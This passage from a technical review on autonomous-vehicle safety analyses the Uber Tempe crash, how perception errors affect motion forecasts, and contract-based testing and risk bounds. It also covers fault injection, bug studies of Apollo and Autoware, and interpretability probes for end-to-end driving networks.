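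Finally, a category can be too coarse. Predictors use labels such as "vehicle" and "pedestrian" to forecast how an object will move, so the forecast may be wrong for a road user who fits none of the labels, even if the tracker measures her position perfectly.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the seconds before the crash from the vehicle's logs. The car was a modified Volvo with lidar, radar and cameras, and its software had separate steps for classifying objects, predicting their paths and planning the car's motion.

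Uber's software could label an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", and the label determined the object's assumed goal. The software generally predicted that vehicles and bicycles in a traffic lane would continue along it. It gave "other" objects no goal and treated them as stationary. It also gave no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, although it could predict that one would cross if it kept classifying her as a pedestrian and measured her velocity. Whenever the label changed, the predictor ignored all of the object's earlier positions.

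| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar, as in all later rows) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
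| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

The sensors reported no failures, and the system detected the woman and tracked her until the crash. But it never classified her as a pedestrian, and it did not recognise an emergency until 4.4 seconds after it first detected her.

The table shows two separate faults. First, each change of label deleted her history, so the predictor ignored positions the car had already measured and treated someone who had been walking across the road for several seconds as a new, stationary object. Second, when the label stayed the same for long enough to build up some history, the predictor assumed the wrong goal. The software had no label for a person pushing a bicycle across the road. "Bicycle" was a reasonable label for part of what the lidar measured, but it led the software to predict that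 she would travel along the lane.

The planner added further delay. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned to steer right around a stationary object. By 1.2 seconds this was no longer possible, and avoiding her required braking harder than the software's limit of 7 m/s². In such emergencies the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and gave the human operator time to take over. At 43 mph (69 km/h), the car covers about 19 metres in one second. Uber had also designed the software not to brake hard if braking could only soften a collision, so with 0.2 seconds left it sounded an alert and started to slow the car gradually. The car hit her at 39 mph.

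Uber told the NTSB that it had introduced the suppression because of concern about false alarms. Unreliable perception therefore also affected the planner indirectly, through a precaution that slowed its reaction to a real hazard. Removing the precaution would probably not have prevented the crash, because the software also limited the build-up of braking to 5 m/s³. At that rate, braking takes 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², and only 1.2 seconds remained. The software needed a correct prediction earlier to avoid the crash.

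After the crash, Uber changed the predictor to keep an object's history when its label changed, and to allow for pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks. It also removed the suppression and raised the limit on how fast braking could build up. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber then ran the recorded sensor data through a September 2018 version of the software. Uber reported that this version would have classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and started braking more than four seconds before it. The simulation was Uber's own, and the new version contained other changes, so the result doesn't show how much keeping the history contributed.

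The software errors were only part of the cause. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. Uber had also deactivated Volvo's emergency braking, and the NTSB criticised the company's safety culture.

The crash supports both sides of the comparison between modular and end-to-end systems. Readable interfaces let investigators trace the error to particular rules, which Uber could change directly. But Uber's test vehicles had already driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators said they occasionally met pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks. The same outputs had been available all along, yet Uber had not used them to correct the rules before someone died.

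### Forecasting from real detections

The crash is a single case from a development system. To measure more generally how perception errors affect forecasts, Xu, Chambon and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Motion Forecasting with Real-World Perception Inputs*, used nuScenes, a public dataset of recorded city driving. They took two conventional forecasters, AgentFormer and LaPred, trained on clean tracks from human annotators, and replaced those tracks with the output of real perception systems, including those inside UniAD and ViP3D, another jointly trained network. They could then compare UniAD's and ViP3D's own forecasters with conventional ones that received the same detections and tracks.

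The main score, forecasting average precision (mAPf), runs from 0 to 1. A forecast counts as correct only if the detected vehicle is within two metres of a real one and the best of several predicted paths ends within four metres of the real vehicle's final position. The score therefore penalises missed vehicles and false detections as well as bad forecasts. The displacement error is the average distance between the best predicted path and the real one, measured only for vehicles that the perception system detected. In the results below, each forecaster could propose five paths.

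| Detections and tracks from | Forecaster | mAPf (higher is better) | Displacement error in metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | AgentFormer | 0.388 | 1.85 |
| Human annotators | LaPred | 0.588 | 1.55 |
| ViP3D | AgentFormer | 0.056 | 2.42 |
| ViP3D | LaPred | 0.092 | 2.61 |
| ViP3D | ViP3D | 0.021 | 4.02 |
| UniAD | AgentFormer | 0.069 | 2.53 |
| UniAD | LaPred | 0.123 | 2.68 |
| UniAD | UniAD | 0.094 | 2.07 |

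LaPred's score fell by almost 80 per cent when it received UniAD's tracks instead of the annotators'. Joint training did not close this gap. ViP3D's forecaster did worse than both conventional forecasters on detections from ViP3D's own network. LaPred had a better mAPf than UniAD, but UniAD's forecasts were closer to the real paths of the vehicles it found. Xu and colleagues conclude that conventional methods outperform end-to-end ones, which is too strong for UniAD. Their comparison also tests only forecasting, because LaPred used detections from a jointly trained network.

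A further experiment helps separate identity errors from detection errors. Xu and colleagues gave LaPred the true positions of all vehicles but let a tracker decide which positions belonged to the same vehicle. The tracker switched identities 165 times, and LaPred's mAPf fell only from 0.757 to 0.730. (These scores are higher than those in the table because the test settings differed.) With MUTR3D, a camera-based tracker that also had to detect the vehicles, the score fell to 0.198. That tracker switched identities only 11 times, but it missed vehicles 6,727 times.

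Missed and misplaced vehicles were therefore a much bigger problem than switched identities in this dataset. Part of the fall comes from the scoring, which counts a missed vehicle as a failed forecast. But LaPred's displacement error also rose by 56 per cent, from 1.21 to 1.89 metres, for the vehicles that the tracker did find. Rare identity errors may have little effect on an average like this but still matter greatly when they affect a road user who is about to cross.

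Xu and colleagues found that fine-tuning a forecaster on perception outputs, the imperfect data it will receive in use, did not easily remove the gap. Other researchers have changed the interface between tracking and forecasting. In *MTP* (2021), Weng, Ivanovic and Pavone give the forecaster several possible sets of tracks instead of one, so that a wrong match need not be final. *Whose Track Is It Anyway?* describes a forecaster that receives detections instead of fixed tracks, along with a measure of how likely each pair is to belong to the same object. Both methods keep information that a conventional tracker discards, and developers can use either in a modular stack.

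Xu and colleagues averaged their main score over cars, trucks and buses, so it does not cover pedestrians or cyclists, which limits what their experiments show about safety. Ivanovic and Pavone (2021) warn in *Rethinking Trajectory Forecasting Evaluation* that forecasts with equal scores can lead to very different plans. If the forecast puts the cyclist one metre too close to the kerb, the car may hit her, but if it puts her one metre too far out, the car may only slow down unnecessarily.

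### Does joint training remove the errors?

Joint training can remove some causes of these errors. UniAD's queries can retain cues that a bounding box omits, and training on the final plan favours the cues that help the planner. UniAD has no written rule that deletes a road user's history when their label changes, although it could learn to do something similar. None of this helps when the sensors barely register a road user or when the training data lacks a kind of behaviour.

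Some jointly trained systems do better than the ones Xu and colleagues tested. In *Forecasting from LiDAR via Future Object Detection*, Peri, Luiten and colleagues (2022) trained a network to detect where objects will be in the future and then work backwards to where each one started, which avoids the usual step of building a track first. They report better overall accuracy than both modular and end-to-end alternatives. They also found that simple methods could score well by exploiting the standard forecasting measures, and introduced the combined detection and forecasting measures from which Xu and colleagues took their main score. Their result shows that end-to-end forecasting can work well, but it doesn't isolate the effect of joint training, because the new method also poses the problem differently.

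Ablations, in which developers remove one part of a system and measure what changes, give more direct evidence about how information moves inside a network. Hu and colleagues' ablations of UniAD supported using both motion forecasting and occupancy prediction for planning, but they made these comparisons on recordings. UniAD's forecaster hardly used the map that the network produced. When Xu and colleagues gave it an empty map instead, its mAPf, now with six paths allowed, fell only from 0.117 to 0.112, and after fine-tuning without a map it was 0.118.

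LaPred depended much more on its map. Its score fell from 0.760 with an accurate map to 0.302 with a map that another network had predicted from sensor data. Fine-tuning on predicted maps raised the score to 0.499, only slightly above the 0.460 it reached after fine-tuning with no map. Before fine-tuning, AgentFormer did worse with predicted maps than with an empty one.

Whether UniAD's map was right or wrong therefore made little difference to its forecasts. A tester might mistake this for robustness, when the forecaster was ignoring useful information about where the road goes. For the same reason, a high score for UniAD's map is weak evidence that its forecasts are good. Engineers have to test whether one module actually uses another's output before relying on that connection in a safety argument.

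Joint training also makes errors harder to locate with the usual engineering methods. Failure modes and effects analysis starts with each component and traces the effects of its possible failures. Fault tree analysis works back from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it. In *HySAFE-AI*, Pitale, Frtunikj and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA argue that both methods assume clear components and traceable causes, which large networks lack. A traditional fault tree for the Tempe crash could have separate branches for the wrong label, the lost history and the suppressed braking, whereas one for an end-to-end system would represent the entire network as a single node.

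Pitale and colleagues propose dividing the network into blocks, such as the encoder and the trajectory planner, and listing the typical failures of each. They rate each failure from 1 to 10 on how severe it is, how often it occurs and how hard it is to detect, then multiply the three ratings. Mispredicting the motion of other road users in bad weather scores 9 × 7 × 4 = 252, tied for the highest score in their example. The ratings are expert judgements, so they can help a developer decide what to investigate first, but they don't measure failure rates or show that an error started in the block it is listed under.

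*Li-ViP3D++*, which presents a recent design for joint perception and forecasting, acknowledges that modular designs make errors easier to attribute. But it says they still lack a demonstrated, practical way to stop errors from accumulating while running fast enough for a vehicle.

Xu and colleagues used recordings, so their results don't show how many forecast errors would end in a collision. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) calls for benchmarks that test forecasters under realistic conditions, including detection and tracking errors. It also identifies the gap between open-loop and closed-loop evaluation as one of the field's most pressing problems.

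A useful closed-loop test would run the same stack twice through the same simulated scenes, first with its own detections and then with the true positions and speeds of all road users. The difference in collisions would measure the harm from perception errors. Engineers could then inject single faults, such as a detection that arrives half a second late, to find which matter most. A modular stack allows both experiments. With UniAD, engineers can blank out a module's output or degrade the camera images, but they cannot write the correct queries for the second run.

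## Does testing each module show that the whole vehicle is safe?

Before an engineer can test a module alone, she has to decide what it must do. She can write this down as a contract, which sets out what the module may assume about its input and what it must then guarantee about its output. For the cyclist behind the van, a modular stack might have these four contracts:

| Module | May assume | Must guarantee |
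|---|---|---|
| Detector | At least half of the cyclist is visible, in daylight, within 40 metres | It reports her within 0.2 seconds, with a position error below 0.5 metres and a speed error below 1 m/s |
| Predictor | The report is within those limits | She stays inside the predicted area for the next three seconds |
| Planner | She stays inside the predicted area, and the car has room to stop before it | The trajectory keeps at least 0.2 metres away from the area |
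| Controller | The trajectory is within the car's physical limits | The car stays within 0.2 metres of the trajectory |

Each module's guarantee has to cover what the next module assumes. The engineer can then prove on paper that the car will not hit the cyclist if all four contracts hold, the cyclist is visible enough, and the car has room to stop. The engineer still has to test that each of the four modules meets its contract, but each of these is a smaller job than testing the whole vehicle.

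### The risk bound

Real modules sometimes break their contracts, so the argument needs probabilities. Let H be the event that the vehicle causes harm. Let Bᵢ be the event that module i breaks its contract, meaning that its assumption was true but its guarantee was not. Harm happens either with at least one broken contract or with none:

P(H) = P(H and at least one Bᵢ) + P(H and no Bᵢ)

The first term cannot exceed the probability that at least one contract breaks, which in turn cannot exceed the sum of the separate probabilities. Therefore

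P(H) ≤ Σᵢ P(Bᵢ) + P(H and no Bᵢ)

Mobileye's argument multiplies failure rates because several things have to go wrong together to cause harm. Here a single broken contract may be enough, so the bound is the sum of the rates, but it doesn't require the failures to be independent.

Module tests can estimate the sum. The last term, the specification gap, is the probability that harm occurs even though every module meets its contract. If only the cyclist's front wheel is visible, the detector's assumption doesn't hold, so it can miss her without breaking its contract. A guarantee can also be badly chosen. Uber's predictor in the Tempe crash had a rule for discarding a road user's history, and it would have passed a test against a specification that included that rule.

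Module tests cannot measure the gap, because each one compares a module only with its own contract. The engineer can make the gap smaller by making the contracts stricter, for instance by requiring the detector to report a cyclist when only one wheel is visible. The detector will then fail to meet its contract more often, but she can measure how often.

### Rare errors and common errors

Suppose two stacks differ only in their detectors. Detector A hardly ever breaks its contract, but when it does, it misses the cyclist completely and the car hits her. Detector B misses her for a single frame in one out of ten encounters, which almost never causes a collision. The numbers below are invented.

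| Source of risk | Breaches per million encounters | Breaches that end in a collision | Collisions per million encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 10 | All | 10 |
| Detector B | 100,000 | One in a million | 0.1 |
| Predictor, in both stacks | 2 | All | 2 |
| Planner and controller, in both stacks | 1 | All | 1 |
| Specification gap, in both stacks | None | Does not apply | 0.5 |

The stack with detector A has at most 13.5 collisions per million encounters, and the stack with detector B at most 3.6. Detector B breaks its contract 10,000 times as often, yet its stack has the lower risk. The simple bound is useless for that stack, because it allows 100,003.5 collisions per million. A tighter version weights each breach by the chance that it causes harm:

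P(H) ≤ Σᵢ P(Bᵢ) · P(H | Bᵢ) + P(H and no Bᵢ)

The extra factor depends on how fast the car is going, how the planner reacts to a lost object and where the cyclist is, so it is not a property of the detector. Even a precise measurement of the detector's average accuracy is therefore not enough to determine the vehicle's risk.

The engineer could rewrite detector B's contract so that it only forbids losing the cyclist for more than 0.3 seconds. Breaches would become rare and the bound would be useful again. But a car at 50 km/h travels about four metres in 0.3 seconds, and whether that gap is safe depends on the planner and the brakes. If another team later changes the planner so that the car passes closer to parked vans, someone has to check the detector's contract again, even though the detector hasn't changed.

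### Searching for errors that matter

*Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017) proposed a way to find the perception errors that lead to a crash. Falsification means searching for a case in which a system violates its specification. Searching directly through camera images is hopeless because there are 256 to the power of 1.8 million possible colour pictures of 1,000 by 600 pixels.

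They therefore first simulate the vehicle without pictures, once with an imaginary classifier that is always right and once with one that is always wrong. Starting conditions that are safe with the first and unsafe with the second form a "region of uncertainty", where perception errors can make the vehicle unsafe. They then test the real classifier on pictures that match this region and put the errors they find back into the full simulation.

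In their main example, an emergency braking system approaches a stationary car. Radar measures distances up to 30 metres, and beyond that the system relies on an image classifier called AlexNet. When the vehicle started 40 metres away at 25 mph, AlexNet's failure to recognise the car in one image led to a collision. When it started 45 metres away at the same speed, the same kind of error was harmless. Another classifier, Inception-v3, failed to recognise a car less than five metres away, but this had no effect because the system doesn't use the classifier at that distance.

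In a second example, they trained a small network to detect cows on a simulated road. It was right on 95 per cent of its validation images, but most of the errors they tried in the simulator made the car hit the cow.

Any collision in the simulation with perfect perception is caused by the rest of the system. If only the classifier has a contract, these collisions count toward the specification gap.

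Dreossi and colleagues look for counterexamples and do not claim to prove a system safe. In the braking example, they varied only the car's sideways position, its distance and the image's brightness. The real classifier may also lead to worse behavior than either of the two imaginary ones, because an error that comes and goes can be worse than a constant one. In the Tempe crash, the system deleted the woman's tracking history each time it changed her label, which would not have happened with a constant wrong label. A search confined to the region of uncertainty could miss such a case.

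*Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) describes another way to avoid searching all possible images. The method computes the set of states from which a camera-guided controller will reach an unsafe state, then uses that set to find the images that cause these failures.

### Contracts for learned perception

A proof needs a contract that a network's errors never break, but nobody can specify exactly what a cyclist looks like. Astorga, Mitra and colleagues introduced perception contracts to get around this problem. In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026), a perception contract M assigns to each true state x of the vehicle a set M(x) of acceptable perception outputs. Within a stated range of environments, the network's output must always lie in M(x), and as long as it does, the vehicle must never leave a chosen set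 of safe states.

A simple lane-keeping example shows how such a contract differs from a demand for accuracy. Let x be the car's distance from the lane centre in metres, with left as positive, and y the distance that the network reports. At each step, the controller moves the car by half the reported distance, so its new position is x − y/2. To keep the car within 0.8 metres of the centre, the contract is

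M(x) = { y : |x − y/2| ≤ 0.8 }

When the car is 0.8 metres to the left of the centre line, any report between 0 and 3.2 metres is acceptable. A report of 3 metres is harmless, even though it is off by 2.2 metres. A report of −0.2 metres is off by only 1 metre, but it wrongly locates the car to the right of the line, so the controller steers it further left, to 0.9 metres. Averaging the errors would rank the harmless report as the worse of the two.

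According to *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, earlier work had built such contracts from data for lane keeping and automated landing, and used them to prove that a car stays in its lane. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) contains more case studies of landing by camera. The second condition is proved mathematically, but when developers build the contract from data, their evidence for the first condition comes from samples. Someone still has to show that the network behaves the same way on images they didn't sample. The proof also doesn't cover environments outside the stated range, such as a wet road at dusk if all the data came from dry days.

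### From test images to the risk of leaving the taxiway

A tester can work with the probabilities of the network's errors instead of requiring that the errors stay within a set. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) does this for an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along taxiways. A network called TaxiNet uses each camera image to estimate the plane's heading and its distance from the centre line, and a controller steers accordingly. The plane must stay within 8 metres of the centre line and turn no more than 35 degrees away from it.

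They divided distances into five classes and headings into three, then counted how often TaxiNet confused one class with another on 11,108 test images. For example, it classified a straight heading correctly in 67.5 per cent of cases and as a heading to the left in 30.4 per cent. They then replaced the camera and the network with these probabilities. Combining the probabilities with simple models of the controller and the plane gives a Markov chain, in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current one. Software can then compute how likely the plane is to break either limit within a given number of steps.

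According to the published probabilities, a plane that starts straight on the centre line turns right unnecessarily in about 27 per cent of first steps, mostly because TaxiNet misclassifies its heading as left. It then has a 3.7 per cent chance of turning right again and breaking the heading limit, so about one run in a hundred fails after two steps. The classes are far too coarse for this to be an estimate for a real plane, but the calculation shows how the method uses TaxiNet's error rates on images to work out a risk for the whole system.

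According to the same table, TaxiNet put only 62 per cent of images in the right distance class and 70 per cent in the right heading class, but it reported the wrong side in only eight of the 7,024 images taken away from the centre line. More worryingly, it was right 84 per cent of the time on the centre line but only 25 to 36 per cent of the time in the outermost classes. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest that this happened because TaxiNet was trained mostly on the centre line. An error that moves the plane outwards therefore makes the next error more likely, and a single accuracy figure does not show this.

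Păsăreanu and colleagues also tested a guard that checks the values inside the network for patterns associated with large errors. If an image fails the check, the system takes another one, and it aborts after ten failures in a row. About 82 per cent of images passed, and TaxiNet was more accurate on those, so the computed risk fell. They found a very small probability of aborting and took this as a sign that the guard works well.

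That last result depends heavily on the model's assumption that each image fails independently of the others, which gives ten failures in a row a probability of 0.179¹⁰, or about one in 30 million. If one image fails because the sun is shining into the camera, the next nine will probably fail for the same reason. Successive errors in the estimates are likely to be linked in the same way. The authors state that their test images must be independent samples from conditions that stay the same, and they leave relaxing this requirement to future research. They also computed confidence intervals to allow for the limited number of images, but their software could only handle very short runs within two hours.

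TaxiNet outputs two numbers, but a car's object list can contain dozens of road users, each with a position, a speed and a category. A table of confusions between all possible lists would be impossible to fill, so developers would have to simplify the list first. Everything they left out would again be part of the specification gap.

### Injecting faults

Testers can also create errors on purpose and see which ones the vehicle survives. Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019), in *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, did this in simulation with two modular stacks, NVIDIA's DriveAV and version 3.0 of Apollo, the open-source stack of the Chinese company Baidu. They measured safety by

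δ = d_safe − d_stop

where d_safe is how far the car can travel without hitting anything and d_stop is how far it needs to stop. A fault is hazardous if it brings δ down to zero or below.

Researchers first injected 5,000 faults at random over several weeks, and none was hazardous. They give three reasons. The stacks recompute everything many times a second, so a brief error rarely reaches the brakes or the steering. Filters smooth out sudden changes, and most scenes have nothing nearby to hit.

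Next they listed 98,400 faults that set a module's output to an extreme value, for instance by deleting an obstacle or demanding full throttle. Simulating all of them would have taken 615 days, so they trained a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how the variables in the stack affect each other, to predict how each fault would change δ. In less than four hours it selected 561 faults, and 460 of these proved hazardous when injected. All 460 occurred in 68 of the 7,200 scenes (single camera frames). In one case, another car had just cut in and reduced δ from 20 metres to 2, and a burst of throttle at that moment caused a crash.

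These results support the tighter version of the bound, since the same fault can be harmless in one frame and dangerous in another. Neither figure is a failure rate for real driving, because Jha and colleagues chose the 561 faults for being dangerous and used only six simulated scenarios. The 5,000 harmless faults also offer limited reassurance, because recomputing the scene removes a random error, but a detector that never learned to recognise a half-hidden cyclist will probably miss her again in the next frame.

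### Faults in Apollo and Autoware

*A Comprehensive Study of Autonomous Vehicle Bugs* (Garcia, Feng and colleagues, 2020) gives some idea of where faults occur in modular stacks. It classifies 499 bugs that developers had fixed in Apollo and Autoware, another open-source stack.

| Component | Apollo | Autoware | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 93 | 42 | 135 |
| Perception | 30 | 53 | 83 |
| Localisation (working out where the vehicle is) | 10 | 47 | 57 |
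| Trajectory prediction | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| Control | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Everything else, such as maps, drivers, tools and documentation | 99 | 113 | 212 |

Of the 140 bugs that directly affected driving, 90 affected planning. Garcia and colleagues attributed only five of the 499 bugs to misuse of an internal interface, but that category covers programming mistakes such as calling functions in the wrong order, so the low count doesn't show that mismatched assumptions between modules are rare. If a predictor's code wrongly assumes that every track comes with a second of history, it runs without raising an error, and a reviewer would probably classify the bug as a faulty algorithm, the most common cause with 139 cases.

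The counts also leave out errors that a network has learned, unless someone fixed them by changing the code. They cover only the bugs that developers found and repaired, and don't measure how often each one occurred on the road. Many of the bugs were in planning, where a single network would replace most of the code. Defenders of end-to-end driving can fairly cite this in its favor, but a network can make the same driving mistakes without having a faulty line of code to count as a bug.

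Replacing the planner would not remove all the conventional code either. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) reports a study of 235 bugs in openpilot, an open-source driver assistance system built around a learned driving model. About 31 per cent were in the interface to different car models and 26 per cent in planning and control.

*A First Look at the Integration of Machine Learning Models* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2020) describes 28 learned models in Apollo 5.0, connected by a large amount of ordinary code that filters, corrects and combines their outputs. When the traffic-light model's output is uncertain, for instance, a tracker fills in the colour detected a moment earlier. Testing the model alone would count an error that the tracker repairs. It would also miss that the same repair could make the system treat a light as green for a moment after it has changed.

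Some connections between modules are easy to overlook. Apollo uses the lanes it detects to calibrate the camera, then uses this calibration to refine the positions of obstacles. A contract for obstacle detection would therefore need an assumption about lane detection. Peng and colleagues ran Apollo's automatic tests, which executed 21.5 per cent of the lines of code and 13.3 per cent of the branches, the alternative paths that the code can take. Apollo's developers had not yet tested it thoroughly, although its good interfaces made this possible. Peng and colleagues conclude that testing each model is necessary but not enough.

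### What carries over to end-to-end systems

An end-to-end system has only two natural interfaces, the sensor input and the trajectory. Testers can still write contracts for the parts on either side of the network, requiring the cameras to deliver sharp, correctly timed images and the controller to follow the trajectory. They can also inject faults such as a blocked camera or a delayed frame. But the contract for the network would be roughly "given these images, produce a safe trajectory", which is almost the safety requirement for the whole vehicle.

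Despite their name, perception contracts can also be used for end-to-end systems. In the lane-keeping example, suppose a network like PilotNet directly outputs the correction u, so that the car's new position is x − u. The car stays in its lane if |x − u| ≤ 0.8 at every step, and the proof works as before. The tester has to know the car's true position, but she can get it from a simulator or from instruments on a test track, so the network doesn't need to report it.

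Suppose the car must handle more complicated scenes, with 1,000 visual conditions, such as light, weather and clothing, and 1,000 traffic situations. With a modular stack, the tester can check the detector in each visual condition and the planner in each traffic situation, which takes 2,000 tests. With a single network, any of the million combinations might cause a failure. Modular testing saves this work only if the contracts capture everything relevant to safety that passes between the modules, and the shadow under the van is one reason to doubt that they do.

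If a new detector in a modular stack meets the old contract, the planner's existing tests still apply. But the specification gap may have changed, because two detectors can meet the same contract and make different mistakes.

Some methods ignore the software's internal structure. The testing tool *DriveFuzz* automatically varies simulated driving scenarios and checks for collisions and traffic violations, whichever layer of the software is at fault. It found 30 new bugs across Autoware and the CARLA simulator's driving agent, and three in the simulator itself. Testers could use the same approach on an end-to-end system, but after a crash they would have fewer separate components to check for the cause.

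Auxiliary outputs give testers more to check. For example, a tester can write a contract for the boxes that PARA-Drive draws around cyclists and measure how often the network breaks it. The risk bound remains valid, since it holds for any set of events, but it may no longer be very useful. PARA-Drive's planner doesn't receive the boxes, so the car can hit a cyclist even when the box is perfect. These collisions fall into the bound's last term, which better boxes do not necessarily reduce.

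Developers could measure how informative these tests are by running the system in a closed-loop simulator until it had caused, say, 100 collisions, then counting how many happened while every auxiliary output met its contract. If 90 did, the contracts cover at most a tenth of the simulated risk. If only 5 did, developers can learn a good deal about the vehicle by testing the auxiliary outputs, at least until they retrain the network. The same count for a modular stack would measure its specification gap in the simulator.

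## Can people read what an end-to-end driving network has computed?

Engineers can record every number that a driving network computes, but no designer has assigned those numbers meanings. To use them as evidence, engineers have to find out what information they contain and whether the planner uses it. Suppose a car brakes near a van with a cyclist behind it. A tester would want to know whether the car braked because of the cyclist, since the next scene may contain a cyclist and no other reason to brake.

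### Saliency maps

A saliency map colours each pixel of the camera image according to how strongly it influences the output. The simplest version takes the derivative of an output u, such as the steering command, with respect to each pixel xᵢ:

sᵢ = |∂u / ∂xᵢ|

A high value on the cyclist's wheel means that a small change in brightness there would change the steering. In 2017, NVIDIA's engineers used a related method to make maps for PilotNet, and the maps highlighted lane markings and other cars. The engineers then shifted the highlighted pixels sideways, which changed the steering nearly as much as shifting the whole image. Shifting only the background had a much smaller effect. This test is better evidence than the maps because it measures what the network does when the picture changes.

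Heatmaps of this kind can mislead. In *Driving the Wrong Way*, Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) traced decisions back to the camera image for GTRS, a planner that scores many candidate trajectories and picks the best. They warn that GTRS's image-processing layers can create high values in the centre of the picture, which may hide the real signal. An engineer could easily mistake these values for attention to the road ahead. Heatmaps also show the influence of weather and lighting poorly, because these affect the whole image, and they show nothing useful if the decision depended on the car's own speed.

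Even an accurate map shows only which regions of one image affected one output. If it highlights the van, the network may have treated the van as an obstacle, a landmark, or a place where someone could be hidden. The claim that the network recognised a cyclist needs other evidence.

### Linear probes

A linear probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the activations of a finished network, which they leave unchanged. If h is the list of activations at some layer, the probe estimates the probability of a cyclist as

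p = σ(w · h + b)

where σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Training sets only the weights w and the constant b. Researchers keep the probe this simple on purpose. A large classifier might work out for itself where the cyclist is, and its success would then reveal little about the driving network.

Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, probed three models that receive lists of vehicles and a map instead of camera images. One had learned by imitating human drivers and another by trial and error in a simulator. The third, SMART, predicts the paths of several vehicles at once. The researchers divided the area around the car into 64 squares and trained probes to predict which square another vehicle would occupy one to four seconds later. A probe can predict some of this from the raw input, so they subtracted the score of a probe trained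 only on that input.

In the imitation model, the remaining advantage grew up to about 10,000 training scenes and levelled off. More training also helped the models ignore distant vehicles, but they still did not clearly distinguish nearby vehicles that were approaching from those moving away. In simulated collisions, the signal around the car became strong only in the last second before impact. A car at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres in that second, roughly the distance it needs to stop.

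Jeon and colleagues conclude that the models attend to the dangerous vehicle too late. This is plausible, but they compared the last seconds before a collision with average driving. To show that the delay caused the collisions, they would also need to examine equally dangerous encounters that ended without a collision and find that the models attended to the dangerous vehicle earlier in those.

A probe can also serve as an alarm. Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained linear probes to predict whether a planner would have a collision, run a red light or stop sign, or leave its route within the next two seconds. They used UniAD and two other jointly trained planners, DriveTransformer and VAD, in the CARLA simulator. Each vector that represents a road user, a part of the map or the car's own plan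 receives a risk score ℓₙ, and the alarm combines all N scores:

g = τ log( (1/N) Σₙ exp(ℓₙ/τ) )

The result is always between the average score and the highest one. Suppose 39 harmless elements score −3 and one cyclist scores 5, with τ = 1. The average is −2.8, which corresponds to a risk of 6 per cent. The formula gives 1.3, or 79 per cent, so the risk stays high because of the cyclist even though every other element is harmless.

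The probe warned before 72 per cent of UniAD's failures when the threshold was set so that no more than 5 per cent of harmless frames triggered the alarm. The best alternative, a monitor that checks whether successive plans and controls agree, warned before 57 per cent. Both methods warned before about 50 per cent of DriveTransformer's failures. The probe's average warning time was 1.1 seconds for UniAD and 0.7 seconds for DriveTransformer, counting missed failures as zero.

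False alarms in five per cent of frames amount to three minutes per hour of harmless driving. If a real car failed once in 10,000 hours, there would be 500 hours of false alarms for each failure. A car could not brake at every alarm, but engineers could use the alarms to choose which recordings to examine.

The alarm also depends less on information about other road users than on information about the car itself. When Liang and colleagues retrained the DriveTransformer probe without the representations of other road users, it caught 51 per cent of failures, compared with 31 per cent when they left out the representation of the car's own motion and plan. They say that finding causes would require interventions, and that safety certification would need separate validation.

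### When the planner doesn't use the information

A probe can detect a cyclist in the activations of a planner that ignores her. Let c be 1 if the activations encode a cyclist and 0 otherwise, and let v be 1 if they encode a braking car ahead. Suppose the planner computes its deceleration a, in m/s², as

a = 0 · c + 5 · v

A probe can perfectly detect a cyclist from a network's internal activations even when that information has no effect on the planner's action. Suppose a planner brakes only when the car ahead brakes. In most recordings with a cyclist, a car ahead brakes for her, so the planner brakes too and appears safe. If there is no car ahead, the probe still detects the cyclist, but the planner doesn't brake.

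*Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) describes a clear case of unused information. The researchers made pairs of simulated images that were identical except for one detail, such as which blinker was lit on a truck ahead. They asked six small vision-language models, which answer questions about images, which blinker was on. With the truck five metres away, a probe on the last layer of InternVL3.5 was almost always right, but the model's answers were close to chance. The researchers call this a "cognitive failure", as opposed to a "perceptual failure", where even the probe cannot find the information.

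The result shows that a probe's accuracy can be a very poor guide to a model's output, even when the probe reads the activations from which the model computes its answer. The experiment tested question answering instead of driving, so it doesn't show how often planners fail to use information they encode.

Imitation learning can create the same problem by rewarding shortcuts. De Haan and colleagues called this causal confusion in 2019. In their best-known example, the training images include a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network can predict braking from the light without learning to detect pedestrians. It matches the recorded driving better than a network trained on images without the light, but it drives worse, because the light is an effect of braking.

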